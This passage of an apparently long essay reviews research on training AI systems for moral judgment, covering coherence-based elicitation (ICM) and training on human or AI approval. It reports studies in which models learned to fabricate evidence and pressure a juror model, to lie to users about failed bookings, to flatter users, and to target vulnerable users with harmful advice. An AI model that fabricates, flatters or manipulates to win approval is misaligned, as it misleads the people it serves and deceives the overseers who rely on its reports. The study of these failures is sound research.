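Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a classifier can score perfectly on coherence by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the classifier gives "yes" the probability p₊ = h and "no" the probability p₋ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. For example, a classifier that called an act wrong whenever its description contained an even number of words would score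 perfectly.

The proof shows only that such classifiers exist, not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the classifiers learned to detect the added word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the classifiers learned to detect that opinion. They had found whatever feature was most prominent in the model, which for moral questions could easily be what most people think.

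Later researchers tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the model's internal activity into clusters and adjusts each one separately, to remove prominent but irrelevant features before the search begins. A more ambitious approach changed the objective.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of statements and look for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels D the score

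U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. P(D) measures mutual predictability by adding up the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

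1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the labels so far.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks over time so that the search becomes stricter.

The developer then trains the model on the labels it has produced.

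One of Wen and colleagues' examples shows how ICM handles the two-repairs problem. It compares the harmlessness of lying and honesty, and of cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labels that favour honesty and correct code are logically consistent, but so are labels that favour lying and cheating. The model assigns a higher probability to the first set because it has learned from human text what "harmless" means. ICM therefore breaks the tie in favour of whatever labels the model's training text makes natural.

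A model trained on ICM's labels was 90.9% accurate on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct answers. It was 68.0% accurate at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% for one trained on labels from human crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and it scored about as well overall as one trained on high-quality human labels.

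Another experiment gave ICM a task it should fail. The correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the instructions only asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected good poems with the sun. For the same reason, ICM would fail to pick out a moral idea that hardly anyone has written about, however good it was.

### ICM on moral questions

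*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments, using four open models and two large collections of everyday moral questions, Norm Bank and ETHICS. On a sample from Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, more accurate than those from chatbots with ordinary training. On the commonsense questions in ETHICS, Mistral-7B improved from 67% to 96%. Utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, were harder, and the same model reached only 60%.

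They also used ICM to build a reward model and trained a chatbot against it for 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. This chatbot won 71.7% of comparisons with one trained in the same way on human labels.

These are good results, but accuracy here means agreement with present-day people. Norm Bank records what crowdworkers thought and is presented as a description of their views, not a standard. ETHICS uses short scenarios labelled by annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and leaves out scenarios on which too few annotators agreed. This is sensible for testing whether a model understands ordinary morality, but it removes the disputed questions on which a better view would differ from common opinion. If a model had reached a moral insight that the annotators lacked, its answer would have been marked wrong.

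A third test is closer to the question of inclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, such as refugees, atheists and disabled people, and asked models whether each group has each right. The untrained models were wrong in 12.0% of cases and the chatbots in 9.9%. ICM reduced this to 4.1%. It mostly did so by extending rights to groups that the models had denied them, although a model could also have become consistent by denying a right to everyone.

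This is the best evidence that coherence can push a model towards including people. It probably did so here because these models were trained on a great deal of modern text in which human rights belong to everyone. The smallest improvements were for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, on which modern text is more divided. Running ICM on a model such as Talkie, which was trained only on old text, would be a good test of whether coherence still favours inclusion when the surrounding culture does not.

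Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to capture the values of particular groups, including thirteen nationalities and supporters of different American parties. They put ICM's labels in the prompt as examples instead of retraining the model. With these examples, a 70-billion-parameter model predicted the most common answer in each country 71.7% of the time, against 71.2% with correct labels from surveys. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

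Much of the improvement came from coherence itself. When Mahbub and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones, performance on both surveys fell by about eight points. Knowing that someone's opinions fit together evidently helps a model predict the rest. But the method improved predictions for both Democrats and Republicans, who disagree about a great deal. It found a coherent set of values for each party, and the coherence score is no basis for preferring one to the other.

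In one part of the same study, coherence and accuracy moved in opposite directions. ICM did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. Mahbub and colleagues took the questions on which it was least certain, fixed four labels per country to match the survey answers, and ran the search again. Coherence fell in all three countries because the search had less freedom, but accuracy rose, in Nigeria's case by more than 30 points to 70%. Since they chose the three worst countries, some of the improvement might have come from chance. However, fixing four labels on randomly chosen questions brought Nigeria only to 42%, so most of the gain seems to be real. The model's original labels for Nigeria were coherent but often wrong, and adding a few survey answers corrected many of them.

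### Why the starting point matters so much

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why these methods work and what limits them. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model gives the whole set. They prove that, among a broad family of methods, favouring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the model's initial expectations are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. The paper also connects this to reflective equilibrium, as a process that can make beliefs more accurate as well as more coherent.

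In mathematics, a model's expectations are often close to the truth, since most textbooks are right. In ethics, a model trained on human text starts close to what people believe, and the theorem doesn't establish whether those beliefs are right. It even suggests that coherence training would work against unusual moral views. If a model assigns one set of moral judgments a thousandth of the probability it assigns another, the less likely set scores about ten points lower, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

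Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something other than truth stands out. They asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, but nearly all the methods they tested sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They also mixed arithmetic problems with claims about what society ought to do, hoping the methods would be confident about the arithmetic and unsure about the claims, but the methods were about equally confident about both. They did not test ICM, which takes a lot of computation, but they included a method that takes less and produces labels of similar accuracy. A developer who used such a method on disputed moral questions could get firm, consistent answers with no sign that the questions were disputed.

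More optimization doesn't reliably help either. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that simple methods achieve most of what ICM does. One method, which feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples and removes contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap between an unaided model and one given correct examples. But when the training data grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, the simple methods mostly stopped improving, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing. The collapse happened when the model kept producing new labels during training, so its mistakes fed into the next round. Labelling everything once at the start prevented it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in models rewarded for matching their own majority answer.

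Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM with the original code. On the task of choosing the more helpful and harmless reply, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but they could identify the peak only because they had human labels. On a moral question where human opinion may be wrong, a developer would have no such labels and couldn't tell when to stop.

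## What happens when a model is trained to win endorsement?

Coherence training compares a model's judgments only with each other. Asking people to evaluate those judgments is a natural remedy, because they can reject a view that is consistent but repugnant. Developers also have long experience training models on approval from users, who rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and from paid raters, who choose between pairs of answers.

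Approval depends on the judgment and the evaluator, and a model can change either one. Suppose 60 of 100 panel members accept a model's argument that a farming practice is wrong. The model could raise that to 80 by finding a better argument. It could also invent a study of animal pain or leave out the farmers' best objection. Or it could drop the argument and defend whatever most of the panel already believed. The reward is the same in every case, so training strengthens whichever approach the model finds first and can repeat most easily.

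Changing the evaluator's mind isn't wrong in itself. In 1788 British abolitionists printed a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly captives were packed aboard. It changed minds by giving people accurate information. A forged plan might have changed just as many, and in that case an approval score would have been equally high for both.

### Persuasion without lying

A persuader can mislead people without saying anything false. In Bayesian persuasion, a theory the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender decides what evidence a receiver gets. The receiver knows this and reasons correctly.

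Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a juror convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the juror convicts only the 30 who are guilty. Suppose instead that the prosecutor orders an investigation that returns "incriminating" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A juror who sees that result calculates a 30/60, or 50%, chance of guilt and convicts. Convictions double to 60 and half of them are wrong, even though the prosecutor didn't lie and the juror reasoned correctly.

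Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built training environments on this theory. They took disputed claims from debating websites and similar collections, and used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to shift another model's stance on them, with larger shifts earning larger rewards. The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and could also persuade models it had not trained against. Many of the claims are matters of opinion, which makes the task closer to moral disagreement than most persuasion games. It also means the researchers had no answer key for judging whether the other model's views had improved.

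### The Old Bailey experiment

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (October 2026) reported an experiment in which they could check what the persuader said. They used 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. One model, the prosecutor, had three turns to persuade a second model, the juror, to convict. After each turn, the juror gave a probability of conviction.

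Writing μ₀ for the juror's belief at the start and μ₃ for its belief after the third turn, the reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀,

plus a small bonus for using the right format. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the prosecutor stuck to the evidence. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The main prosecutors were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which trained for 100 steps on 1,121 trials. Wei and colleagues kept the other 100 trials for testing.

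Training raised the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The juror started at 0.1, so the smaller model moved it to an average of 0.59 before training and 0.96 after. Over the same 100 steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

One trial was that of Francis Smith, who shot Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The evidence included weeks of rumours about a ghost. The prosecutor model told the juror that no one had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, a claim that appeared nowhere in the evidence. The models also distorted actual evidence and put more direct pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

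The same models also made up substantially more than before in conversations that were not part of their training, when they had to persuade someone to view a house or eat better.

After training, the model fabricated more when the juror was harder to convince, using false information in 73% of trials with the neutral juror and in nearly all trials with the stubborn one. A moral view that improves on current opinion will usually meet evaluators who start out against it. If the pattern holds for moral arguments, training would therefore encourage the most fabrication for the claims that a developer most wants people to assess fairly.

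### Why the reward favoured dishonesty

Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutor's methods into 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned because those strategies distort the facts or coerce the listener. Across 8,800 games, they measured how strongly each strategy was associated with a higher final belief, adjusting for the strength of the case and for the model and instructions used. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument and several other honest strategies also had positive associations.

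Honest persuasion also earned rewards, so a model could in principle have improved by getting better at it. But the reward didn't favor honesty, and making up a fact is presumably easier than finding a good inference in a fixed list of evidence. The associations don't prove that any one strategy changed the juror's mind, since a model may combine several in the same speech.

The prosecutor did not always recognize that its claims were false. Wei and colleagues gave the models fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked whether each was true. Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognizing that the claims in any given set were false. All the models did worse when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. A developer who asks a model whether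 it is being honest may therefore get a sincere but mistaken answer.

The juror in this experiment was a model, but that matters less than it may seem, because developers often use AI judges to supply approval scores. It matters more that the experiment was about guilt rather than morality. Wei and colleagues could count fabrications only because each trial had a list of evidence. A moral argument may contain factual claims that someone can check, such as whether fish feel pain, but there is no list of evidence for checking the claim that a fish's pain matters less than a dog's.

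### What reduced the dishonesty

The simplest remedy was to describe all 42 strategies in the prompt and mark which ones were unacceptable. Before training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. The benefit faded as training went on. The models correctly listed the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning but still used them in their speeches.

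Training the prosecutors on good examples first helped more. Wei and colleagues collected 614 games in which a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, had persuaded the juror without misaligned strategies, and had the prosecutors imitate them. This cut misaligned strategies by 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger one. Much of this gain also disappeared once the models trained on the juror's belief, although they stayed more honest than models that hadn't seen the examples.

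Changing the reward worked best. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy in a game, so a lie increased the reward only if it raised the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. After 200 steps, the smaller model used 57% fewer of these strategies, or 72% fewer if it had started from the good examples. The penalty also limited the gain in persuasiveness. The belief shift grew by 27% with the penalty alone and 31% with the examples as well, compared with about three quarters without the penalty. The penalty was more effective against coercion than against false or distorted claims.

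The models were also taught to recognize fabrications. They became almost perfect at it but kept using about as many misaligned strategies as before.

The penalty may have reduced dishonesty by less than was measured, because the same model played the juror, decided when to apply the penalty and measured how much dishonesty remained. The prosecutor could have improved its results partly by learning which false claims that model fails to detect. An independent judge, or a person with the evidence list, would have better measured how much the penalty improved honesty.

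### Users who are easy to please

The prosecutor in the Old Bailey game always had to argue for conviction, but an ordinary chatbot can argue for any conclusion, so it can also win approval by agreeing with the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

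The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics, and then trained on the conversations with the best and worst ratings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to do harmful things they already wanted to do, agreeing with their political views, however extreme, and telling them that failed bookings had gone through.

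Williams and colleagues had written the simulated users to reward such answers, which most real people presumably wouldn't. So for the conversations about personal problems, they ran a version in which only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognize those users from notes about their character and gave them harmful advice, while treating everyone else well.

A developer could easily miss this. If only 2% of conversations go wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). This model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. An average approval score can rise even while the model treats a few people very badly.

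The obvious defences only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead subtly talked users out of booking, for instance by suggesting that a film festival might be tiring.

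A model can target an evaluator in this way only if it has information about them. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it. A developer who trains on moral approval could reduce the risk by keeping the raters anonymous, but the model could still exploit weaknesses that most people share.

### Experiments with people

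For some time the best-known evidence about human evaluators came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training on approval, to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave people a few minutes to check each result. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

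Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the study's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The code cut the stories so short that the model usually could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model did not see the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the experiments, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward, but they did not repeat the part with human judges. The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where a model can earn approval by being right. It may be a better guide to cases where neither the model nor its evaluator can check the answer, as with some moral questions.

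A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), measured persuasion directly. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

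One of their methods was close to training on endorsement. They built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would move someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score, a form of the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues studied. The table shows, in percentage points, how this and three other changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

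| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply that the reward model preferred (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to use fabricated information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

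The first row is the most relevant. Without the reward model, these models moved opinion by 7.3 points, so selection made them about a third more persuasive and slightly less accurate. The GPT-4o comparison shows a bigger trade-off, but OpenAI has not published what changed between the versions, so we can't tell whether pressure to please users caused it.

The last row suggests that false claims were not what made the models persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate ones were especially effective. In the Old Bailey game, by contrast, false information was one of the strategies most strongly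 associated with a change of belief. People may respond differently from model jurors. If so, a penalty for false claims might reduce persuasiveness less with a human panel than it did in the Old Bailey game.

The inaccuracy was considerable, even as a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in their views, so a developer can't remove the model's influence just by waiting a few weeks before asking for approval.

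It is less clear how much of this applies to moral questions. Hackenburg and colleagues tried moral reframing, in which the model recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and it worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Facts probably mattered so much because political issues raise many factual questions. When a dispute is mainly about values, a model has fewer facts to offer and may have to rely on other methods.

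Training for persuasion doesn't always succeed with people. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in stages and tested its writing on 835 Americans, who read short texts on ten political issues. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the previous stage. A further stage, which taught the model which of two arguments had changed more minds, added only 0.03. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost the reverse: imitation did nothing and the reward model helped. Neither team trained a model through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning against live human reactions, so neither study shows what much stronger optimization would do.

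### The advice that people prefer

The evidence closest to everyday moral judgment comes from personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models approved of the poster's actions 51% of the time.

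Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or didn't. On a 7-point scale, those who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute.

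Across the three experiments, people also rated the agreeable model's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described it as objective or fair. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the answers that left people less willing to make amends.

The study has two limitations. First, it used a Reddit community's verdict as the standard for who was in the wrong, and that verdict is itself a kind of endorsement score. The study therefore shows that people involved in a conflict disagree with outsiders reading about it. The outsiders are probably the better judges here because they have less to gain from a flattering answer, but their verdict would not correct for a prejudice the whole community shared. Second, Cheng and colleagues measured which answers people prefer but did not train any models, so the study does not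 show what a model learns from those preferences.

An incident at OpenAI suggests what a model might learn. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

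According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before release, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The company therefore used approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked.

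### When persuasion favours the truth

Some experiments point the other way. In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared rewarding debaters for winning with rewarding them for helping the judge find the right answer. The questions were about short stories that only the debaters could read.

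They held a tournament between 35 instructions in styles such as logic, flattery and deception, without retraining the models. One version of the tournament ranked instructions by how often they won, and the other ranked pairs of instructions by how often the judge reached the correct answer. In each round they discarded the worse half and had a model write variations on the rest. After 20 rounds they tested the best instructions on new questions.

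The instructions chosen for winning generalized better. In 10 of 12 comparisons, their accuracy dropped less between the training questions and the new ones than that of the instructions chosen for truth, and the largest difference was almost 14 percentage points. This is partly because the instructions chosen for truth often did better on the training questions and so had more accuracy to lose. But on new questions, the instructions chosen for winning frequently matched or beat them, even though the tournament had never rewarded accuracy. In one set of tests, instructions that won more debates also led the judge to more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.89.

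Reedi and colleagues built on earlier debate experiments. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers, and Samuel Arnesen and colleagues reported that training models to win debates against copies of themselves improved the judge's accuracy. So optimizing for persuasion doesn't always mislead an audience.

A simple formula brings out what these results depend on. Let a be how convincing the available material for the right answer is to this judge, and b how convincing the material for the wrong answer is. Let k be the skill of the two debaters, who are equally good. Suppose the judge picks the right answer with probability

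1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b))).

If the truth has a small advantage, with a − b = 0.5, then raising the debaters' skill k from 1 to 3 increases the judge's accuracy from 62% to 82%. If the judge finds the wrong side's material slightly more convincing, with a − b = −0.5, the same increase in skill lowers accuracy from 38% to 18%. Better debaters make the judge more likely to pick whichever side has the material the judge finds more convincing.

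In the reading task, that side is usually the correct one. The story determines the answer, so a debater defending the right one can quote passages that really support it. The opponent has read the same story and can object to a false claim. The Old Bailey game had evidence but no defence lawyer, which may be one reason making things up worked so well there. When someone asks for advice about a personal conflict, there is usually no one to argue the other side either. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable answers were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, which a debater speaking for that person would have raised.

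Deception can succeed even when a model faces an opponent. In one of Reedi and colleagues' tournaments, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, logical strategies led for most of the 20 rounds, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective, because it can encourage deception, and suggest also rewarding correct answers.

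A developer working on moral judgment can easily add an opponent to argue the other side. Debate might help with the factual parts of a moral question, such as what an animal can feel or what a law would do. The developer would find it much harder to supply correct answers for the parts that depend on values, or to ensure that the better view starts with an advantage. The self-judged tournament in *Consistency Is Not Validity* also set moral arguments against each other, and it barely reduced sycophancy. When a question depends on values, the judge's existing sympathies largely determine which side has the more persuasive arguments. For example, if Liverpool merchants had judged a debate on the slave trade in 1750, they would still have picked the winner even with an opponent of the trade there to speak.

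## Does it help to count only endorsement after reflection?

The people who preferred flattering advice had usually heard only one side and judged the advice soon afterwards. Developers could ignore quick approval and instead ask what people would endorse after learning the facts, hearing the objections and taking time to think.

History gives some support to counting only endorsement after reflection. John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s and knew the conditions on board as well as anyone. A poll of slave captains in 1752 would have counted him in favour of the trade, although he already had most of the relevant facts. He had yet to reflect on them, which took him decades. He publicly condemned the trade in 1788, more than thirty years after leaving it.

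### Ideal advisers and extrapolated wishes

In ethics, the idea appears in ideal-advisor theories. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that these theories take a person's good to be roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as in intellect, her situation and the lives open to her. The ideal self wants these things for the actual person, not for itself. A version of you that knew every language would have no use for a dictionary but might still advise you to buy one. These theories are about a person's own good, but in 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a similar test for morality, on which an act is right if an impartial observer who knew all the facts would approve of it.

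*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) was an early proposal to build something similar into AI. It suggested that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI should follow that belief over his decision, because Fred would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less.

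Yudkowsky wanted the process to allow for moral progress by finding practices that seem as normal to us as slavery once did and that we would later regard as crimes. He also recognized that predictions of what we would later want become less trustworthy the further they go. He called a wish "distant" if the person's present self would find it hard to understand, and said it had the most "spread" if it was close to random. Distance and spread should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than they weaken a warning. For example, if our remote descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, we have a decent reason not to destroy all of it but a poor reason to fill our lives with it.

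Nobody can run this procedure, so a score based on it would be an AI system's prediction of what people would endorse after reflection, and only people as they are now could check that prediction. If the same system made the prediction and received the score, it would be grading its own work.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed a process that real people can complete in about 15 minutes. They asked 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, how a chatbot should handle a difficult request. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and a third from someone asking what weapons the Capitol rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The process had five steps:

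1. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when answering, and asked about their own past choices if they offered only a slogan.
2. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to look for that matter for their own sake. One card might be about helping the girl find older people whose experience could give her perspective.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
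4. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The values and arrows make up the moral graph.
5. PageRank, an algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages, ranked the values.

"Wiser" here means that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one. This definition lets us call a change an improvement without settling what morality rests on.

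The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. The ranking also reflected relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. Nobody had to decide in advance who the experts were. This is encouraging because moral progress often begins with people who have experienced something the majority hasn't, but the test covered only one value on one topic.

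The trial's weak point is that GPT-4 conducted the interviews, chose which values to compare and wrote each story so that the change looked like a gain in wisdom. The trial showed that people often agreed with such stories, but not that they would reject an equally well-written story about someone becoming less wise. The near absence of loops is also weaker evidence than it seems, since GPT-4 may have proposed changes in consistent directions. A simple check would be to show half the participants each story in reverse. If majorities endorsed both directions, their agreement would come from the way the stories were written.

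Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and they did not train a model on the graph in this trial. They expect the graph to resist overoptimization because each value applies only in its own context. That would limit how far a model pushes a value that has already won, but the model could still try hard to make a value win. PageRank may even increase the incentive to do this, because a value that beats the current leader inherits much of the leader's support. One persuasive story that helps a value beat the leader could therefore matter more than many stories elsewhere in the graph.

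### Who supplies the material?

People need facts, arguments and examples to reflect on, and someone has to choose and order them. If the system being scored does this, it influences its own score.

The system can decide a person's verdict without lying or hiding anything, by choosing the order in which it presents considerations. Suppose twelve true considerations bear on whether a practice is wrong. Six each double the odds that it is, and six each halve them. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all twelve will end at 50%. But most people stop once they feel sure enough. Someone who stops at 80% certainty either way will condemn the practice if the first two considerations they hear come from the first group, and accept it if they come from the second, even though all twelve were available.

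Reflection can make the problem of persuasion worse. An hour of reflecting with a chatbot gives it dozens of chances to find what persuades the user, whereas an instant thumbs-up follows a single answer. If the developer rewards the user's final approval, training will favour whichever sequence of topics most often produces it.

### Which reflection counts?

Suppose a developer could remove this influence and give everyone all the relevant information in a neutral form. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the result could still depend on the procedure. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. It is unclear whether her ideal reflection should include reading the novel, because she would call it brainwashing beforehand and an insight afterwards.

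Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to find a procedure that is best whatever anyone thinks of it, and full information is the most plausible candidate. But information doesn't settle how to weigh one value against another, and people who learned the same things in a different order might end up with different values.

Another option is to use the procedure for reflection that a person favours now. But people are often undecided about how to reflect, just as they are about what to value. They can also favour a bad method, such as one that fixes their beliefs early and shuts out later evidence.

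The remaining option is to use the procedure a person would favour after reflecting, but this is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, because someone who has been brainwashed will usually approve of the brainwashing. Participants' satisfaction with a process, even at 89%, is therefore weak evidence that it led them to better moral views.

A moral realist can reply that the right procedure is the one that leads to the moral truth. That may be so, but to identify that procedure she would need some other way to recognize the truth. Carlsmith allows that many reasonable procedures might agree on a good deal, especially on what to reject. Where they disagree, he thinks that people have to choose and that their choice creates a standard instead of discovering one.

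A developer can also raise the score through the choice of reflection procedure. Suppose approval of the same model varies between procedures with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A developer who tries ten procedures and reports the highest score will, on average, add about 8 points to the typical result without changing the model.

### Two advisers with opposite principles

An experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how far guided reflection can make people's moral views diverge. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontology, using moral rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, and another to argue from utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

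In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each of them discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two advisers and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, without an adviser.

In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a better outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other half, the benefit is too small and both theories reject the harm. Comparing the halves gives separate estimates of the two inclinations. If someone rejects a share c of the harmful acts when the theories agree and a share i when they conflict, then

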